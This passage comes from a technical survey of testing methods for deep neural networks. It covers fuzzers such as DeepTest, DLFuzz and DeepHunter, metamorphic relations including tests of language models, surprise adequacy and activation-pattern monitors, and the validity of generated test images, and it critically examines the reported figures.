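DeepTest tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a contest run by the online school Udacity. Each network takes camera images and outputs a steering angle. DeepTest can alter the images in nine ways, by changing the brightness or contrast, by shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating or blurring the image, or by adding fog or rain.

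The search applies two transformations of random strength to an image and keeps the result if it raises neuron coverage. It then starts from the new image and tries the successful transformations again before choosing others at random. After a set number of failures, it moves on to another image. Tian and colleagues compared the coverage from this search with the coverage from the 100 seed images and from 7,000 images made by applying one transformation at a time to the same seeds.

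| Network | Seeds | Single transformations | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, image part | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, part 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The guided search needed only 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo to reach higher coverage than the 7,000 images did. However, it could combine transformations, whereas each of the 7,000 images had only one. A random search over the same combinations would have shown how much the feedback contributed, but Tian and colleagues did not run one.

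Their rule for judging outputs is not a pure metamorphic relation. To balance false alarms against missed faults, they settled on a bound that uses the seed's human label:

(label − output for altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ is a number that the tester chooses. The bound needs no new label, but it does need the old one. In return, it can catch a network that makes the same large mistake on both images.

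The bound is wide. Each network outputs a steering angle divided by 25 degrees, the car's maximum. Chauffeur's error was 0.06, so with λ = 5 the limit on the squared error is 0.3, which allows about 13.7 degrees on either side of the label. If the label is 0, Chauffeur can steer 10 degrees one way on the original image and 10 degrees the other way in fog without exceeding the bound. The bound is even wider for less accurate networks. Epoch, with an error of 0.10, can be 17.7 degrees off.

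The number of reported errors depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Simple transformations | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Tian and colleagues chose λ = 5, which gives 6,339 errors. Of these, 4,112 (about 65%) came from one network, Rambo, under one transformation, fog. Rambo takes the differences between three consecutive camera images as its input. Fog that lowers the contrast of all three would also shrink those differences, and this one weakness could account for thousands of the errors.

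Tian and colleagues manually reviewed the reports and judged 130, or 2%, to be false alarms because the network's steering was in fact safe. The rate was 8% for simple transformations and 0.8% for fog. For Rambo in rain, 11 of 27 reports were false alarms. They call this review subjective and approximate, and it covers only reported errors, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors the bound missed.

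DeepTest can miss faults because of how it filters the simple transformations. Rotating an image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, so a violation may not be an error. To exclude such cases, DeepTest counts violations only for transformations that leave the network's average error close to its original value. In the 330 reports, the difference was at most 0.03. But average error also rises when a transformation doesn't change the correct angle and the network gets it wrong. Suppose a certain blur puts Chauffeur 17.5 degrees off on a tenth of the images and doesn't affect its output on the rest. The mean squared error would rise by about 0.04, and the filter would discard every violation the blur caused. If the blur affected only one image in fifty, the violations would count, even though the fault would be rarer.

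Retraining Epoch on some of the foggy and rainy images lowered its error from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The training and test images were random samples from the same recording, so many test images probably had near-duplicates in the training set.

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replaced these simple image effects with driving scenes from a generative network and found thousands of inconsistencies in three networks from the Udacity contest.

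### DLFuzz

DeepXplore needs several networks for the same task, which can be hard to find. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, kept its gradient search but compared a network's label for an altered image with its label for the original. Their program alters the image to increase

obj = (sum of the probabilities of the k next most likely labels) − c + λ × (sum of the activations of m chosen neurons),

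where c is the probability of the original label. By default, k is 4 and m is 10. Suppose a network gives an image of a 4 the label 4 with probability 0.90, and the next four labels have probabilities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. Without the neurons, the objective is 0.095 − 0.90 = −0.805. If a series of small changes lowers the probability of 4 to 0.44 and raises that of 9 to 0.50, with 0.05 for the next three labels together, the objective is 0.11. The label is now 9, and the program reports an error.

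The program also keeps intermediate images that raise neuron coverage and lie within a small distance of the original, and continues the search from them, so one seed can lead to several reported errors.

Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on three digit classifiers and three ImageNet classifiers, using 20 seed images for each. DLFuzz found 47 and 54 errors on two of the digit classifiers, compared with 20 for DeepXplore, and 89 on VGG16, compared with 13. On average over the six networks, DLFuzz's neuron coverage was 2.86% higher and its changes to the images were about 90% smaller. It also took about 20% less time per error on average, but 59% more on ResNet50, because choosing among 94,056 neurons was slow.

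The error counts are not a fair measure of the two methods. DeepXplore found 20 errors from 20 seeds, so it apparently reported at most one per seed, in which case it could not have found more. The other method's smaller distances are also partly due to design, since DeepXplore imitates changes in lighting and objects in front of the lens, which are inherently visible.

DLFuzz's oracle depends on the changes being small. If the altered image still shows the same object, two different labels cannot both be right. Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 reported images and found that each still showed the original object. This is good evidence that few of the reports were false alarms, though the inspectors had built the tool. Attackers use the same kind of change in adversarial examples, and a camera is unlikely to produce it by accident.

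It is harder to tell what the activations contributed. Guo and colleagues tried four ways of choosing neurons, including picking those that earlier tests had activated most often and those activated least often, and all four gave similar coverage. The paper has no comparison with λ set to zero, which would have shown how many errors the program finds without using the activations.

### DeepHunter

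DeepHunter, the fuzzer that had exposed thousands of quantisation errors in ResNet-50, was also designed to test single networks. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues define its oracle as O(x′) = O(x), where O gives the correct label and x′ is an altered copy of the image x. An error occurs when the network labels x correctly but gives x′ a different label. Testers need labels to choose seeds that the network already classifies correctly, but they then know that the answer for x′ is the wrong one, provided that the alteration has preserved the correct label.

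A fuzzer that keeps altering its own images can easily break that condition. Two rotations of 20 degrees add up to 40, and a shift after a rotation may push part of the object out of the picture. DeepHunter therefore allows only one geometric change (a shift, scaling, shear or rotation) in an image's history. It can change brightness, contrast, blur and noise repeatedly, as long as their combined effect stays within a limit.

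*Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the first description of the system, sets this limit using the number of changed pixels and the largest change to any one of them. A few pixels may change by any amount, but if many change, each may change only a little. A geometric change would break this limit because shifting an image even slightly alters most of its pixels. DeepHunter avoids this by comparing the image with a copy of the seed that has undergone only the same geometric change.

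The 2018 version works on batches of images and groups coverage counts into buckets, a practice from ordinary fuzzing. If counts of 4 to 7 form one bucket and counts of 8 to 15 the next, a rise from 5 hits to 6 adds nothing, but a rise from 5 to 9 counts as new behaviour. Buckets give the fuzzer more guidance than a record of whether something has happened, without rewarding every small difference. The later version for feedforward networks, in which each neuron has one output per image, records only a 0 or a 1 for each item.

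Unlike TensorFuzz, which favours recent additions, DeepHunter mainly picks images that it has altered least often. Xie and colleagues compared five settings on the digit classifier LeNet-4, starting from 500 seeds and running 2,000 rounds with neuron coverage as the guide, except in the last setting:

| Choice of the next image | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Favouring images altered least often | 2,096 |
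| Uniformly at random | 2,030 |
| TensorFuzz's strategy | 680 |
| DeepTest's strategy | 677 |
| Random testing without coverage guidance | 390 |

Favouring recent images made the fuzzer miss about two thirds of the errors it otherwise found, probably because it worked mostly on descendants of a few seeds, which soon reached the limit on allowed changes. Taking into account how often an image had already been altered was hardly better than choosing uniformly. Odena and Goodfellow had found that favouring recent inputs was faster, but they were looking for a rare numerical fault that took many steps in one direction to reach. An image that changes its label may be only one or two steps from any of the 500 seeds, so it is worth trying them all.

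Like the batch fuzzer's violations, these figures count images, not distinct faults. But they are not inflated by repeatedly altering failing images, because DeepHunter continues only from images that pass. In the published paper, Xie and colleagues reported that up to 98% of altered images kept their meaning.

### When the relation does not hold

A violation is evidence of a fault only if the relation is true of the inputs in question. Turning a photograph of a dog upside down leaves it a photograph of a dog, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9. If a tester nevertheless requires the same label for both images of the digit, the results are as follows:

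| Label for the 6 | Label after turning | Correct labels | Result of the equality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | Both | False alarm |
| 6 | 6 | First only | Missed fault |
| 9 | 9 | Second only | Missed fault |
| 9 | 6 | Neither | Flagged, correctly |

The network that reads both digits correctly violates the wrong relation, and the two that each make one mistake satisfy it. Retraining a network to satisfy this relation would make the network worse.

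The tester can fix the relation by requiring that a 6 become a 9, or avoid the problem by allowing only small rotations. A limit of 5 degrees would raise almost no false alarms, but it would miss a network's failures on digits slanted by 20 degrees, which people read easily. The best limit may vary with the digit and the writer's handwriting.

Fog is a harder case because the answer depends on which output the tester checks. The road bends the same way in fog as in sunshine, so the steering angle should stay about the same, but the speed should change. Under a relation that requires equal speeds, a car that slows from 80 to 60 kilometres per hour in fog fails, while one that continues at 80 passes. Tian and colleagues tested networks that only steer, and expected their techniques to extend readily to braking and acceleration. The search might extend to them, but the relation would have to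 change. Requiring the speed in fog to be no higher than in clear weather would remove the false alarm, though a car that slowed from 80 to 79 would still pass.

In text, a small change of wording can reverse a question. "Which team did Ajax beat in the final?" and "Which team beat Ajax in the final?" use nearly the same words, and a program that paraphrases thousands of questions will sometimes turn one into the other. A model that answers both correctly then appears inconsistent. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, one of the three language models they were testing, to write their more complex follow-up inputs. In preliminary tests it seemed to do this reasonably well, but the researchers did not formally validate it.

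Such mistakes occur even where the input has a written grammar. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote relations for testing ordinary software. One relation, for a library that reads the data format YAML, was that adding spaces to the end of a text would not change its content. This is true of most YAML texts, but not of certain blocks that end without a line break, so the test raised false alarms. After the researchers showed ChatGPT some of these cases, it corrected the test for similar inputs, but false alarms continued on others.

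### Human review of language-model tests

Cho and colleagues ran the largest test of such relations on language models up to that time. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36, and applied those 36 to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests. The relations covered four tasks, including answering questions about a text and judging its sentiment. On average, the models' answers violated the relation in 18% of tests.

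The researchers then examined 937 violations by hand. About 62% were real faults, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which describes the same experiment. The other 38% or so were false alarms, which the paper attributes to the ambiguity of language. Tian and colleagues found only 2% false alarms for driving images. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one relation, and a tester would have to check a sample of violations for each.

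A relation can be a good test even if models often violate it. The highest violation rate, 80%, came from swapping two entities in a one-way relationship. If a text says that Anna is Ben's mother, a model asked for Ben's relationship to Anna should answer "child". Cho and colleagues list this relation among those with few false alarms, so most of the violations were real errors by the models.

At the other extreme, two relations produced almost no violations in about 3,000 tests each. One states that if sentence A implies B and B implies C, the model should not judge that A contradicts C. This relation is logically sound, but it rules out only one of the three possible answers. The models' answers disagreed with the labels in about 27% of these tests, but the relation exposed almost none of the mistakes.

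The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their violation rate can't be used to estimate the rate for current models. The false alarms may be a more lasting problem, because Cho and colleagues found that results varied far more between relations and tasks than between models. If the 937 violations were representative, every 100 tests produced about 11 real faults and 7 false alarms. A model with half as many faults would still trigger the false alarms that come from faulty paraphrases, so fewer than half of its violations would be real faults.

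Cho and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs at random from each dataset, transformed them and compared the answers. They did not use activations or search for new internal states. Outsiders cannot read GPT-4's activations, but the weights of Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 are public, so a tester could record those models' activations and use them to choose which texts to transform next.

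## Unfamiliar activations as a sign of error

The methods described so far use activations to guide the search and check the output against a stated property, a second model or a metamorphic relation. Testers can also use activations to check the output. They record a network's activations on its training data and treat a large difference from these on a new input as a warning that the output may be wrong. This requires no second model and no label for the new input. The warning's usefulness depends on how often unfamiliar activations come with wrong outputs.

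### Surprise adequacy

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed a score for how much an input's activations differ from those of the training data. They call the list of activations for an input x its activation trace, a(x), and often take it from a single layer. The score has a likelihood form and a distance form.

The likelihood form (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one. It centres a bell-shaped curve K on each of the N training traces, averages the heights of these curves at a(x) and takes the negative logarithm:

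LSA(x) = −log[(1/N) × (sum over training inputs t of K(a(x) − a(t)))].

Suppose a layer has one neuron with activations of 1 and 2 in training, and K is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. At an activation of 1.5, the average height is 0.352 and LSA is 1.04. At 4.5, the average height is 0.0092 and LSA is 4.69. Kim, Feldt and Yoo calculate LSA for a classifier using only the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as x.

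The distance form (DSA) is a ratio:

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(t₁)‖ / ‖a(t₁) − a(t₂)‖.

Here t₁ is the nearest training input that the network puts in the same class as x, and t₂ is the training input nearest to t₁ that it puts in a different class. The denominator adjusts for how far apart the classes are. This form works only for networks that sort inputs into classes, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo did not apply it to networks that output a steering angle.

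In an invented example, a layer has two neurons. The training images of the digit 4 have traces (1, 1) and (2, 1), and those of the digit 9 have traces (5, 1) and (6, 1). The denominator is 3 for all four new images below, because (2, 1) and (5, 1) are 3 apart. The tester flags any score above 0.5.

| Trace | Correct digit | Network's label | Distance to t₁ | DSA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
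| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | Passes, correctly |
| (2, 6) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1.67 | False alarm |
| (4, 3) | 4 | 9 | 2.24 | 0.75 | Flagged, correctly |
| (5, 2) | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0.33 | Missed fault |

The second image may show an unusually written 4 that the network can still classify correctly. In the fourth, the network misclassifies a 4 as a 9, and its activations resemble those for an ordinary 9.

### Surprise coverage

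Kim, Feldt and Yoo also wanted to rate whole test sets, and argue that a good set should range from inputs much like the training data to very different ones. Their measure, surprise coverage, divides the scores from 0 to an upper limit U into n equal buckets and gives the percentage of buckets that contain at least one test's score. With U = 2 and n = 4, the scores of the four images above fall in the first, second and fourth buckets, so their coverage is 75%. Adding more images with scores below 0.5 would not raise it.

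The upper limit is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising and still useless as a test. For example, a traffic sign would surprise an animal classifier, but it doesn't matter which animal the classifier picks. When distance scores up to 2 were divided into 1,000 buckets, the MNIST test images covered 46.0% of the buckets. Adding 1,000 adversarial examples from each of five attacks raised coverage to 72.3%.

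Kim, Feldt and Yoo also used the score to choose images for retraining. They drew 100 adversarial or synthetic images either from the whole range of scores or from a narrower range that began at zero. The whole range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. In one of them, accuracy on adversarial digits was 28.69% after retraining on images from the whole range and 15.60% after retraining on images from the lowest quarter.

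### How well surprise predicts mistakes

When Kim, Feldt and Yoo sorted the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by surprise, accuracy fell as they included more surprising images. This supports a link between surprise and error on average. Most of their other evidence concerns detecting adversarial examples, which they measured with AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. Using the distance form of surprise and all neurons, they reached 0.97 to 0.99 on MNIST, depending on the attack, and 0.72 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10.

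Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, repeated part of the MNIST experiment on 100 separately trained copies of a classifier. The distance form averaged an AUROC of 0.97 for adversarial digits and 0.84 for digits with more realistic damage, such as altered contrast. The likelihood form averaged 0.92 and 0.78. Its AUROC for adversarial digits ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across copies that differed only in the randomness in training, so a result from a single network may be misleading.

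These figures measure how well the score separates altered images from unaltered ones, regardless of whether the network labels them correctly. Flagging a damaged 7 that the network still classifies as a 7 counts as a success in the experiment, but it would be a false alarm for a tester looking for wrong labels. An AUROC of 0.84 for damaged digits therefore does not show that the score finds 84% of the network's mistakes, or that 84% of the images it flags are mislabeled.

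In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) ranked unlabelled tests so that people could first label those most likely to reveal an error. Across four case studies and eight test sets, DeepGini, a score computed from the softmax probabilities alone, did better than surprise coverage and neuron coverage, as did simpler measures such as the probability of the predicted class. A tester using that probability would check an image with a top probability of 0.51 before one with 0.97, without recording any activations inside the network.

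Surprise adequacy also takes a lot of computation and memory, because the distance form compares each new trace with every training trace. Weiss and Tonella calculate that with 60,000 training images and 1,600 neurons, checking eight batches of 32 images in parallel could take more than 98 gigabytes of memory. Using less training data reduces the load, and Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella found that a random third of it gave nearly the same AUROC for adversarial digits. A later variant reduces the load by replacing the stored traces with a table of covariances. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reports that the camera maker Axis Communications compared surprise adequacy with other measures and chose a different one, partly because the calculation did not scale to its data.

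### Activation patterns checked at run time

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) use a simpler comparison, recording only whether each neuron in a layer near the output is on (1) or off (0). After training, they run the training images through the network again and store the patterns of the correctly classified ones, separately for each class. When the network classifies a new image, a monitor raises a warning if the image's pattern is not among those stored for the chosen class. In one illustration, a network classifies a scooter as a car, but the scooter's pattern matches none of those stored for cars.

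The monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in up to γ neurons. With γ = 1 and a stored pattern of 001, it accepts 101, 011 and 000 as well. The digit classifier's monitored layer has 40 neurons, so with γ = 2 the monitor accepts 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns for each stored one. Cheng and colleagues raise γ step by step and use labelled validation images to check how many of the warnings correspond to real errors.

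Their percentages for MNIST correspond to the following numbers per 10,000 images, of which the classifier mislabelled 119:

| γ | Warnings | Mistakes caught | False alarms | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 100 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the result for γ = 2, where the monitor rarely gives a warning and about 32% of its warnings are real mistakes, compared with an overall error rate of 1.19%. A warning is therefore well worth acting on, but the absence of one means little, since the monitor misses 84% of the mistakes. With γ = 0 it catches 69% of them, but gives about eight false alarms for each mistake it catches.

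They also monitored the stop-sign class of a traffic-sign classifier, where 54.54% of the warnings at γ = 3 were real mistakes. All of the published percentages fit a sample of 240 images, which would make this figure six out of eleven. The monitor would then have caught eight mistakes with 71 false alarms at γ = 0, and six mistakes with five false alarms at γ = 3. This is a much better tradeoff than on MNIST, but it is based on very few images.

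Other monitors use the sizes of the activations. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes one type that stores each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data, the same limits that boundary coverage uses. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes another that warns only if enough neurons are outside their limits.

### Rules that can be proved

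A monitor's warning is statistical. The 32% is a frequency among validation images, and Cheng and colleagues note that it holds in use only if the data stay the same. Yet a monitor is most needed when the data change. For each warning, Cheng and colleagues can guarantee only that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within γ neurons of the new one. The pattern is therefore unfamiliar, but the label may still be correct.

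Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for rules about the output that a program can prove. A rule states that every input with the activation pattern σ receives an output with the property P:

for all x: σ(x) ⇒ P(F(x)),

where F is the network. They illustrate this with a small network that has inputs x₁ and x₂, two layers of ReLU neurons and two output scores:

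- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- g₁ = max(0, 0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂) and g₂ = max(0, −0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂)
- y₁ = g₁ − g₂ and y₂ = g₂ − g₁

Suppose h₁ is on and h₂ is off. Then g₁ = 0.5h₁, which is positive, and g₂ = 0. The scores are y₁ = 0.5h₁ and y₂ = −0.5h₁, so the network always outputs class 1. This proves the result for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. When both neurons are on, the pattern doesn't determine the class, because the input (1, 0) leads to class 1 and (4, 3) to class 2.

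In a larger network, Gopinath and colleagues find candidate rules with a decision tree, which sorts recorded inputs by yes-or-no questions about single neurons. If all the inputs at the end of a path have the property, the path becomes a candidate rule. The rule remains statistical until a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, shows that none exists.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that gives one of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". One candidate rule for "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs, but the solver could prove it only after they added more conditions. In a related proof, the added conditions fixed 48 of the 50 neurons in the layer. Adding conditions makes a rule easier to prove, but the rule then applies to fewer inputs.

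For ACAS Xu, such a proof can show that the advice is right, because people have specified the correct advice for certain ranges of distance, angle and speed. One of these specifications took 31 minutes to prove directly and 7 minutes using a rule about the fifth layer. Digits have no such specification, so a proof that every image in a region receives the label 2 would still be valid if the images showed 1s. Gopinath and colleagues took a 1 that a digit classifier had mislabelled as 2 and used its activation pattern to find a region of images that the network also labels 2.

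### Rules for correct and incorrect answers

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that automates this process and can also learn rules that predict mistakes. A run-time monitor uses the rules to tag each output as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Learning these rules requires labelled examples of both correct and incorrect outputs.

Three of the rules for an MNIST classifier show how much they vary in strength:

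| Rule for | Training images covered | Right on test images (precision) | Share of cases covered (recall) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled 5 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% | Complete, in 15 seconds |
| Correctly labelled 2 | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% | Excludes six of nine other labels |
| Any wrong label | 54 | 80% | 30% | None reported |

The rule for 5 was easy to prove partly because it uses the last layer, whose ten neurons produce the output scores. The rule requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the scores for eight of the other nine digits to stay below that, so the solver had little left to check except the score for 9. The proof also covers only images whose pixels and scores lie within the ranges of the training images that satisfy the rule. The rule for 2 uses an earlier layer, and the solver ran out of time on the labels 0, 1 and 3, so those cases remain undecided.

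The rule for wrong labels comes closest to an oracle. On test images, four out of five of its warnings were right, but it missed 70% of the mistakes.

Gopinath and colleagues then applied the tool to CLIP, a much larger model from OpenAI that matches images with captions. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the best of several captions. It correctly labelled 98.12% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. The researchers took all 97 misclassified pictures and 400 others, recorded 263,168 activations for each, and learned rules from part of this set.

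On the training pictures, the rule for wrong answers had a precision of 100%. On new pictures, its precision was 36.36% and its recall 8.16%. These percentages fit a test set of 100 correctly and 49 incorrectly classified pictures, with eleven warnings, four of them right. Flagging pictures at random would have been right 33% of the time. The rule for correct answers had a precision of 66.99%, about the same as the 67% of all pictures that were correctly classified. Both rules therefore did about as well as guessing on new pictures, though Gopinath and colleagues see potential in them. With hundreds of thousands of activations and only a few hundred training pictures, a decision tree can easily find a pattern that fits by accident.

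Mistakes are also far more common in the test set than in normal use, where CLIP would misclassify about 188 of 10,000 such pictures. At the same rates, the rule would catch about 15 of these mistakes and raise nearly 700 false alarms, so only about 2% of its warnings would be right.

Gopinath and colleagues leave large language models for future work. For these models, a rule based on internal states would have to outperform the entropy score that Khan and T tested, which uses only the probabilities of the answers.

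### Familiar errors and unfamiliar successes

All these warnings rest on the assumption that unfamiliar activations mean a wrong output. But in Cheng and colleagues' MNIST results, when the monitor accepted only exact matches, the network was right on 684 of the 766 images with a new pattern, or 89%. Many new patterns are harmless because a network can recognise a digit from several features, and a new combination of them may still clearly indicate the right digit.

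Accepting more patterns as familiar reduces these false alarms but misses more mistakes. At γ = 2, 100 of the 119 mislabelled digits had patterns that matched or nearly matched those of correctly classified training images. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* acknowledges that the methods it presents do not specify how to handle wrong predictions on familiar kinds of input, or which layer to monitor.

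The choice of layer can reverse a result. Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested the likelihood form on the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes that alter a network's label. In the last hidden layer of their MNIST classifier, the AUROC was 0.38, because the adversarial digits tended to look less surprising than real ones. In the layer before it, the AUROC was 0.996. The distance form reached 0.99 even in the last hidden layer. A tester who does not know what kind of error to expect cannot be sure of choosing the right layer and form.

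Some errors produce familiar activations in every layer because the network learned them from its training data. If a network trained on Pei and colleagues' mislabelled digits classifies a new 9 as a 1, its activations may closely match those of the mislabelled training images. A monitor that stores activation patterns whenever the network's output matches the training label would have stored the patterns from those images as correct.

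## Whether the generated inputs are valid tests

Most of the checks described so far judge a network's output on an image that a program has altered. A flagged output is an error only if the altered image is still one the network is meant to handle. For checks that reuse the seed's label or require the label to stay the same, the altered image must also have the same correct answer as the seed.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels. The input does not have to be realistic, so a digitally altered picture of a dog may look very odd and still be valid because it clearly shows a dog. Ordinary programs can reject invalid inputs, as a square-root function does with a negative number, but a classifier accepts any image of the right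 size. For example, a network that classifies animals will label a picture of a car as an animal.

### Unreadable images and changed labels

Suppose a search starts from an image of a 3 and reports an error whenever the network gives an altered copy a different label. These are some possible outcomes:

| Altered image | Network's label | Result of the comparison with the seed's label |
|---|---|---|
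| Still a 3 | 8 | Flagged, correctly |
| Now an 8 | 8 | False alarm |
| Now an 8 | 3 | Missed fault |
| No digit at all | 8 | Flagged, though no label would be right |

In the second and third rows, the search has closed the gaps on the left side of the 3. The relation is reasonable here, unlike the one that requires a 6 to remain a 6 when turned upside down. A 3 normally remains a 3 after slight changes, but the search made too many of them or started from a 3 that was already nearly closed.

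Comparing two separately trained networks does not use the seed's label, so it still works if the 3 has become an 8, but the image must be valid.

### How people judged the images

Riccio and Tonella compared five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Riccio and Tonella adapted DeepXplore to look for a single network's mistakes. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in its training data. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and moves the points that define the lines.

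Each generator made 100 images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. All except DeepJanus also made 20 for ImageNet. The intended label was 5 for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet, and the tested network gave every image a label other than the intended one.

The researchers recruited 220 people online. Two people looked at each image and either chose a label or said that the image did not belong to the task. In the results below, the first figure is the share of images that both people considered valid, excluding images they disagreed on. The second is the share of valid images that kept the intended label.

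| Generator | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than unreadable images. 90% of Sinvad's house numbers looked valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. People saw a 1 in one of the others. Only about 8% of the images were therefore both valid and correctly labeled, so nearly all of the errors that Sinvad reported on house numbers involved a wrong label or an unreadable image.

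The figures for house numbers are probably too favourable, because they leave out the 24% to 32% of each generator's images on which the two assessors disagreed. The assessors agreed on 68 of DeepXplore's images and considered 52 of those valid, which gives the 77% in the table. Counting all 100 images gives 52%. Validity requires a confident answer, so an image that one of two people cannot place hardly qualifies. The ImageNet figures are based on very few images. For example, Sinvad's 60% is six out of ten.

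### Automatic validators

Human checking is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a second rebuilds the image from the list. After training on digits, a VAE rebuilds digits well and most other pictures badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests an invalid input.

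Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing as examples of invalid inputs when they set the threshold for MNIST. The validator then rejected 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothing. This is an easy test, because the smudged and discoloured digits that a generator usually produces are much closer to real digits than clothing is.

With this validator, Dola and colleagues judged 42% of the images from three generators invalid on average. For MNIST, the validator rejected over 90% of the images in which DeepXplore had covered part of the digit, but under 1% of those with small dark patches. It rejected every image from DeepConcolic, a tool that computes inputs to satisfy a coverage criterion.

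Whether an input was judged valid also depended on the generative model. For every classifier, the VAE rejected at most 46% of DLFuzz's digits, while another model, PixelCNN++, rejected all of them. Riccio and Tonella's assessors considered all of DLFuzz's digits valid, and Guo and colleagues had recognised the original object in every image they inspected.

Riccio and Tonella also tested SelfOracle, a validator from research on self-driving cars. It uses a VAE too, but needs no examples of invalid inputs. The tester chooses what share of ordinary training images SelfOracle may wrongly reject, here 0.01%, and SelfOracle sets its threshold accordingly.

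On average, the two validators agreed with people on 78% of the images, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people considered about 90% of the images valid, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often. Adding up the published counts for the 914 images on which both assessors agreed gives these totals:

| Validator | Agreement with people | Invalid images rejected | Valid images rejected |
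|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 0 of 95 | 0 of 819 |
| Dola and colleagues' validator | 70% | 40 of 95 | 216 of 819 |
| SelfOracle | 81% | 29 of 95 | 107 of 819 |

SelfOracle rejected nearly all of the house numbers from DeepJanus, which were black-and-white drawings, unlike the colour photographs in the training data. These rejections included all 29 that SelfOracle got right, but also 46 images that people could read.

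The validators did worst on DeepXplore's MNIST images. People considered 75 of them valid and 18 invalid. Dola and colleagues' validator accepted all 18 invalid images and rejected 65 of the valid ones, so it was wrong on 89% of them. Many of the valid images had a grey background, which no training image has, and some of the invalid ones were almost completely black or white. A nearly black image may be easy for the VAE to rebuild, because most of an ordinary MNIST image is black.

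On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including some from Sinvad that people saw as incoherent patchworks. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to reconstruct almost any combination of colours and textures. Neither validator checks the label. If a 3 is changed into an ordinary-looking 8, a better model of ordinary digits would be more likely to accept it.

### Why invalid images raise coverage

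Dola and colleagues also measured how invalid images affect coverage scores. They took the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid images that DeepXplore generated for LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons. The valid images activated 36 neurons (69.2%), and adding the invalid ones raised the total to 42 (80.8%). With images from DLFuzz, adding the invalid ones did not raise coverage.

Some of DeepXplore's increase could come from having twice as many images, since another 100 valid ones might also have activated new neurons. A tester can't tell from the score whether valid or invalid images produced the increase. In an ordinary program, invalid inputs mostly run the code that checks inputs and handles errors, so a tester can see that coverage separately. A neural network uses the same neurons to process digits and smudges, so a tester can't separate the coverage this way.

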